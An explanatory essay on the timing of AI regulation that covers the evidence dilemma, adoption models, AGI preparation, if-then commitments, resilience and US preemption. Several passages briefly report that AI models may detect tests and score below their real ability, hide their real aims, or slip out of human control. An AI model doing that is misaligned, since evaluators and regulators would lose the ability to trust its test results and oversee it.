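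The International AI Safety Reports, which a large group of experts prepares for governments, describe a similar "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried mainly that control gets harder with time, and the evidence dilemma adds that people may be harmed before the evidence is conclusive.

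Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release.

### Which risks have governments controlled?

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, concludes that the newness of a technology matters less than whether people already understand how it causes harm. Regulation of pollution from coal power worked, but it came after many people had died. Tighter controls helped cut the estimated number of Americans the pollution killed each year from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.

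Accidents in nuclear power and aviation are harder to predict, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run these systems. Almost everyone agrees that a disaster would be terrible, so companies and regulators build in several layers of protection.

Governments have had more trouble with newly discovered kinds of harm, such as refrigerants' damage to the ozone layer. They have also struggled when the harm depends on how people respond to a product, or when a technology is so loosely defined that a rule can easily miss its target. The article lists AI as one such loosely defined technology.

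The best time to set rules probably depends on the type of AI. Safety engineers already understand how a household robot could knock someone over or how its battery could catch fire, so regulators could write many of the rules for these hazards now. The effects of an AI companion are much harder to predict because they depend on how users, such as lonely teenagers, respond to it. The most capable models might cause harm in new ways, but only a handful of companies build them, so they are easier to supervise than a product with thousands of makers.

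### Reasons to act early

Early rules can prevent people from becoming dependent on something harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after they were clearly harming learning. Companies also have a reason to resist limits on a product that earns them money, and they have more to spend on lobbying once it is successful.

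However, code is easier to change than roads or power stations. A company can alter a chatbot for all its users overnight. Dependence is more serious when people have made changes outside the software, such as selling a car or no longer training junior staff.

Some harms can't be undone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses the possibility that people lose control of advanced AI. Preventing this could require years of technical research and time to build regulators' expertise. If AI progressed extremely rapidly and systems commonly hid their real aims, a government that waited for clear signs of danger might not have enough time for that work.

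Fear of an irreversible disaster could justify restricting almost anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It still rejects waiting for proof when the harm would be severe. For some other risks, it recommends waiting until developers know how the relevant capability will arise, because safeguards are then much easier to design. This division is sensible, but it relies on capabilities improving without large sudden jumps.

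Many rules take a long time to put in place, which is another reason to start early. A government can sometimes speed up the process instead, but not easily when a rule depends on a technical test that nobody has written yet.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. The comparison with AI is useful but imperfect, because there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, while evidence about many of AI's possible harms is thin. The paper's main recommendation, that the first AI rules should help people find and study risks, doesn't depend on the comparison. The paper lists 15 goals for doing this.

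### Reasons to wait

A government that regulates early may regulate the wrong thing. The original proposal for the AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Supporters of early action can reply that legislators added one, and that an existing law gives a legislature something to amend. But amendments also make planning harder for companies, which had to prepare for the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems before those deadlines moved.

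Delaying a useful technology can also lead to avoidable deaths. Waymo's robotaxis had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the insurance institute's study. That study would have been impossible if regulators had kept the robotaxis off the road until it was done. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, writes that the mere prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites research that found a 35% fall in patents for medical implants after it became possible that product liability would be extended.

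Fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer useful implants. Weak rules can hold back a technology too, as the collapse of Cruise's robotaxi service suggests. Bengio and colleagues warn that malfunctions and misuse can erode trust and slow adoption.

Early rules may protect companies that are already large. For example, a $2 million annual audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $10 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies, as California and New York do with their strictest duties. Waiting can also entrench large companies, since the first to attract hundreds of millions of users has an advantage with or without rules.

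### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, many industries use an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster would damage every industry using the new technology, and some couldn't switch back. The damage would be greater if the technology had become more capable. At first nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it look less likely.

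In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t years without one, the chance that it is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t))

which is 13% after 10 years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40.

An industry should switch when

R − 1 > pλη × [1/(r − h) + (D − 1)R/(r − g)]

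The left side is the immediate gain from switching, where R is the quality of the new technology divided by that of the old. On the right, p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive (0.05 a year), and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back (0.5). The part in square brackets is the total value the industry would lose if it couldn't. D is the yearly damage as a multiple of the industry's output, r is the discount rate (4%), h is the old technology's growth rate (2% a year), and g is the new technology's growth rate.

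Waiting is valuable because p, the estimated probability of a disaster, falls with each year without one. If a disaster does happen, industries that waited to adopt the new technology are not locked into it. The table applies the formula to industries with different levels of damage, assuming the two technologies are equally good in year 0.

| Yearly damage after a disaster | Year to switch if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
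| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal to the industry's output | 18 | 9 |
| Three times its output | 35 | 48 |
| Five times its output | 43 | 59 |

Faster growth is a reason for the least dangerous industries to switch sooner and for the others to wait longer. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the longer wait: a more capable technology does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little output compared with what rapid growth will produce later.

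That result depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss counts as about 71 times the first year's loss if damage grows by 2.6% a year (1/0.014). If damage grows by 3.8% a year, the loss counts as 500 times the first year's (1/0.002), so even a tiny risk is enough to delay adoption. A slightly higher discount rate would make the difference between these two multiples much smaller.

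The example shows that caution can be worthwhile even if disaster is unlikely, and that dangerous industries should adopt later than safe ones. But the years in the table are not a timetable for AI. In the example, nobody switches at first, largely because the new technology starts out no better than the old one, whereas most working-age Americans already use generative AI. There are also no good estimates of the damage or the chance of disaster.

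Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A different tax for each industry could correct this, but the government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy would let low-risk industries choose freely and bar the most dangerous ones from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this policy with the AI Act's use of a high-risk category.

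### What would reverse the result

The case for delaying adoption weakens if the possible damage is small, if people can easily stop using the technology, or if regulation can prevent misuse. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans changes that assumption and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

Suppose that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 4 each time. Without any chance to learn, a government should allow it only if the probability of harm, p, is below 25%. Now suppose that using it in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and that the government can then withdraw it. The expected value of allowing it is

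(1 − 4p) + (1 − p) = 2 − 5p

which is positive as long as p is below 40%. The government should therefore accept some risk to find out more.

The next table gives Gans's results on how the chance to learn should change early adoption. A regulator is optimistic if they would allow the technology on present evidence, and pessimistic if they wouldn't.

| How people learn about harm | If use can be reversed | If use can't be reversed |
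| --- | --- | --- |
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may allow some use |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists shouldn't change course |

Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, and they should work for many of the physical dangers of a household robot. They are less informative about products that change how people behave. An experiment lasting a few weeks can't show how ten years with an AI companion affects friendships.

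Gans's category of reversible use needs care when deciding how quickly to release AI companions. A company can withdraw a companion in a day, but that doesn't undo harm such as a child's death. A cautious approach would be to learn first from adults' use and watch closely for signs of dependence or self-harm.

### When to start preparing for AGI

Suppose a rule for AGI takes five years to become binding after it is proposed. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, LEAP's experts gave a median arrival date of 2050 and a first quartile of 2039. A legislature would have to start in 2045 to be ready by the median date, or in 2034 to be ready by the first quartile.

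The overall chance that AGI arrives by 2039 is roughly 20%, allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive before 2100. The table shows the overall chances for different starting dates.

| Start work | Rule becomes binding | Approximate chance that AGI arrives first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2034 | 2039 | 20% |
| 2045 | 2050 | 40% |
| 2060 | 2065 | 60% |

Even a legislature that starts in 2034 has a one-in-five chance of being late. Compared with starting in 2045, starting in 2034 helps only if AGI arrives between 2039 and 2050, which also has about a 20% chance. The earlier start is therefore worthwhile if being unprepared would do more than five times as much harm as having the rule 11 years earlier. The harm from an earlier rule includes the mistakes legislators would make because they knew less. A rule that prevents a catastrophe easily meets this test, but one that slightly improves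 the labels on chatbots might not.

When to start on a rule depends as much on how long it takes to put in place as on the forecast. Work on a rule that takes one year could start as late as 2038, but work on one that takes as long as the AI Act's duties for regulated products would have to start in late 2031. A government that believed the early end of Demis Hassabis's forecast, 2030, should have started in 2025 on a rule that takes five years.

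Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for early arrival, and note that plans for difficult situations are often useful in easier ones. They also point out that when a forecast like LEAP's puts the chance of an event at 20%, a government can't tell from it whether a particular policy would change that chance. It would be more useful to ask the panel how likely serious harm is with and without a proposed rule.

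### Rules that can change with the evidence

If-then commitments are a middle option between setting complete rules now and waiting to set any. A company or government decides in advance what it will do if a particular thing happens. For example, a developer might promise extra safeguards if tests can't rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule this out, and that 12 published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. Most of these efforts are still voluntary.

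If-then commitments avoid the need to predict a date, but someone has to notice when the condition has been met. Companies often choose their own thresholds and run their own tests, and a model that detects a test might score below its real ability. The response also has to be prepared in advance. If a rule takes five years to write and a government starts only after a dangerous capability appears, the commitment helps very little.

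A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to check whether the law still works. Both make early mistakes easier to correct, but a sunset clause can also remove a useful law by accident. A 2015 American law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 because of a budget dispute in Congress. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), a draft AI bill in Congress would extend that law through the 2035 fiscal year. For safety duties, a review clause is usually the better choice because the duties stay in force even if legislators are too busy to act.

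Incident reporting is probably the easiest early rule to justify, because it costs fairly little and provides the evidence that people who want to wait say is missing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues more broadly that carefully designed policy can speed up scientific understanding, which then improves later policy. Aviation regulators already learn much from small failures that hurt nobody. Reporting works less well for slow harms. If someone gradually loses touch with their friends because of an AI companion, no single conversation would count as an incident.

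Pilot zones allow a technology in a limited area so that regulators can learn about it before it spreads. They suit robotaxis because a city can count crashes and stop the service. But a small trial will usually miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, a one-year trial with 10,000 people has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 people. Regulators therefore need to keep collecting data after a successful trial.

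Gans discusses another proposal, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the results it wants, such as a low accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. This might avoid some of the delays in Europe's technical standards. But a regulator that needs customers has a reason to be lenient, so the government would have to check its results.

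### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They point out that the best defences against phishing emails are email filters, secure software and trained staff, rather than limits on the tools people use to write emails. These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI, so money spent on them isn't wasted if AI progresses slowly.

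This approach avoids much of the timing problem because it depends less on knowing which AI system will cause harm or when. Gans similarly suggests investing in cybersecurity, education and social security. He also proposes a digital library of historical records with timestamps nobody can alter, so that people could recognise AI-made forgeries later. In his model, rapid adoption helps reveal AI's harms, but a government gains less from this once it has reduced the possible damage.

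Resilience also has to be built ahead of time. Hospitals can't replace insecure computer systems in a month, and a city that wants buses available when robotaxis stop has to keep paying for them. Resilience also helps less with very large or very fast harms. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this more easily because they expect AI to spread slowly. Someone who thinks AGI might arrive by 2030 has more reason to want direct limits on dangerous systems as well.

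### Finland's study of humanoid robots

The Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future studies new technologies before they become widespread. It commissioned *Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025), which examines what would happen if humanoids became common in homes, factories and streets. Björkroth and colleagues expect the effects to become apparent over 5 to 20 years, or from about 2030 to 2045. They think this is soon enough that Finland should prepare now, but leaves time for society to adapt and influence what happens.

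The researchers divided society into 20 areas, including health care, transport and energy, and used language models to suggest how humanoids might affect each one. Human experts then judged which suggestions mattered. The results include some questions that most robot safety rules barely address, such as whether people who depend on a robot for care might lose the ability to cope without it, and how a country would pay for social security if robots replaced many of the workers whose contributions fund it. The researchers also ask how essential services would continue if the robots failed.

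Björkroth and colleagues describe their work as identifying possible developments, not predicting them. Their list of possible effects doesn't include probabilities, so a legislature can't use it to decide which problem to solve first. A language model can also produce dozens of plausible suggestions in seconds, so a long list isn't evidence that the risks are large. The study is most useful as a source of questions, some of which could become if-then rules. For instance, a government could require care homes to keep enough human staff for emergencies once robots do a certain share of the work.

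The committee's earlier work is a better argument for this kind of preparation. The committee has tracked about 100 emerging technologies since 2013, and its 2018 review, four years before ChatGPT, identified neural networks and deep learning as having the greatest potential for disruption. Repeating the review also showed which technologies had advanced fastest since the previous one, which a single study can't do.

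### Should Congress stop states from making AI rules?

In the United States, the argument about when to regulate has become partly an argument about who may regulate. The Constitution allows Congress to override state laws, which is called preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a national AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

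The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups objected. Roll Call reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

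Supporters of a single national standard have a reasonable case. A language model is the same product in every state, and a small developer may struggle to follow dozens of different laws. A three-year limit would also give Congress a date to reconsider. The draft went beyond waiting by proposing audits twice a year, more often than the yearly audits Illinois will require from 2028.

But states have been much quicker than Congress to pass laws on AI. They can also try different rules and learn from each other, as Illinois did when it added audits to ideas from California and New York. A freeze would end that experiment in years when AI may change a great deal.

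The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, has opposed every such federal attempt since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). While the dispute continues, companies can't be sure which duties will last, so they have a reason to put off expensive preparations.

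The November midterm elections are unlikely to settle whether federal law will override state AI laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If Congress does override state laws, it could reduce the risk of a regulatory gap by keeping each state duty in force until a federal replacement becomes binding.
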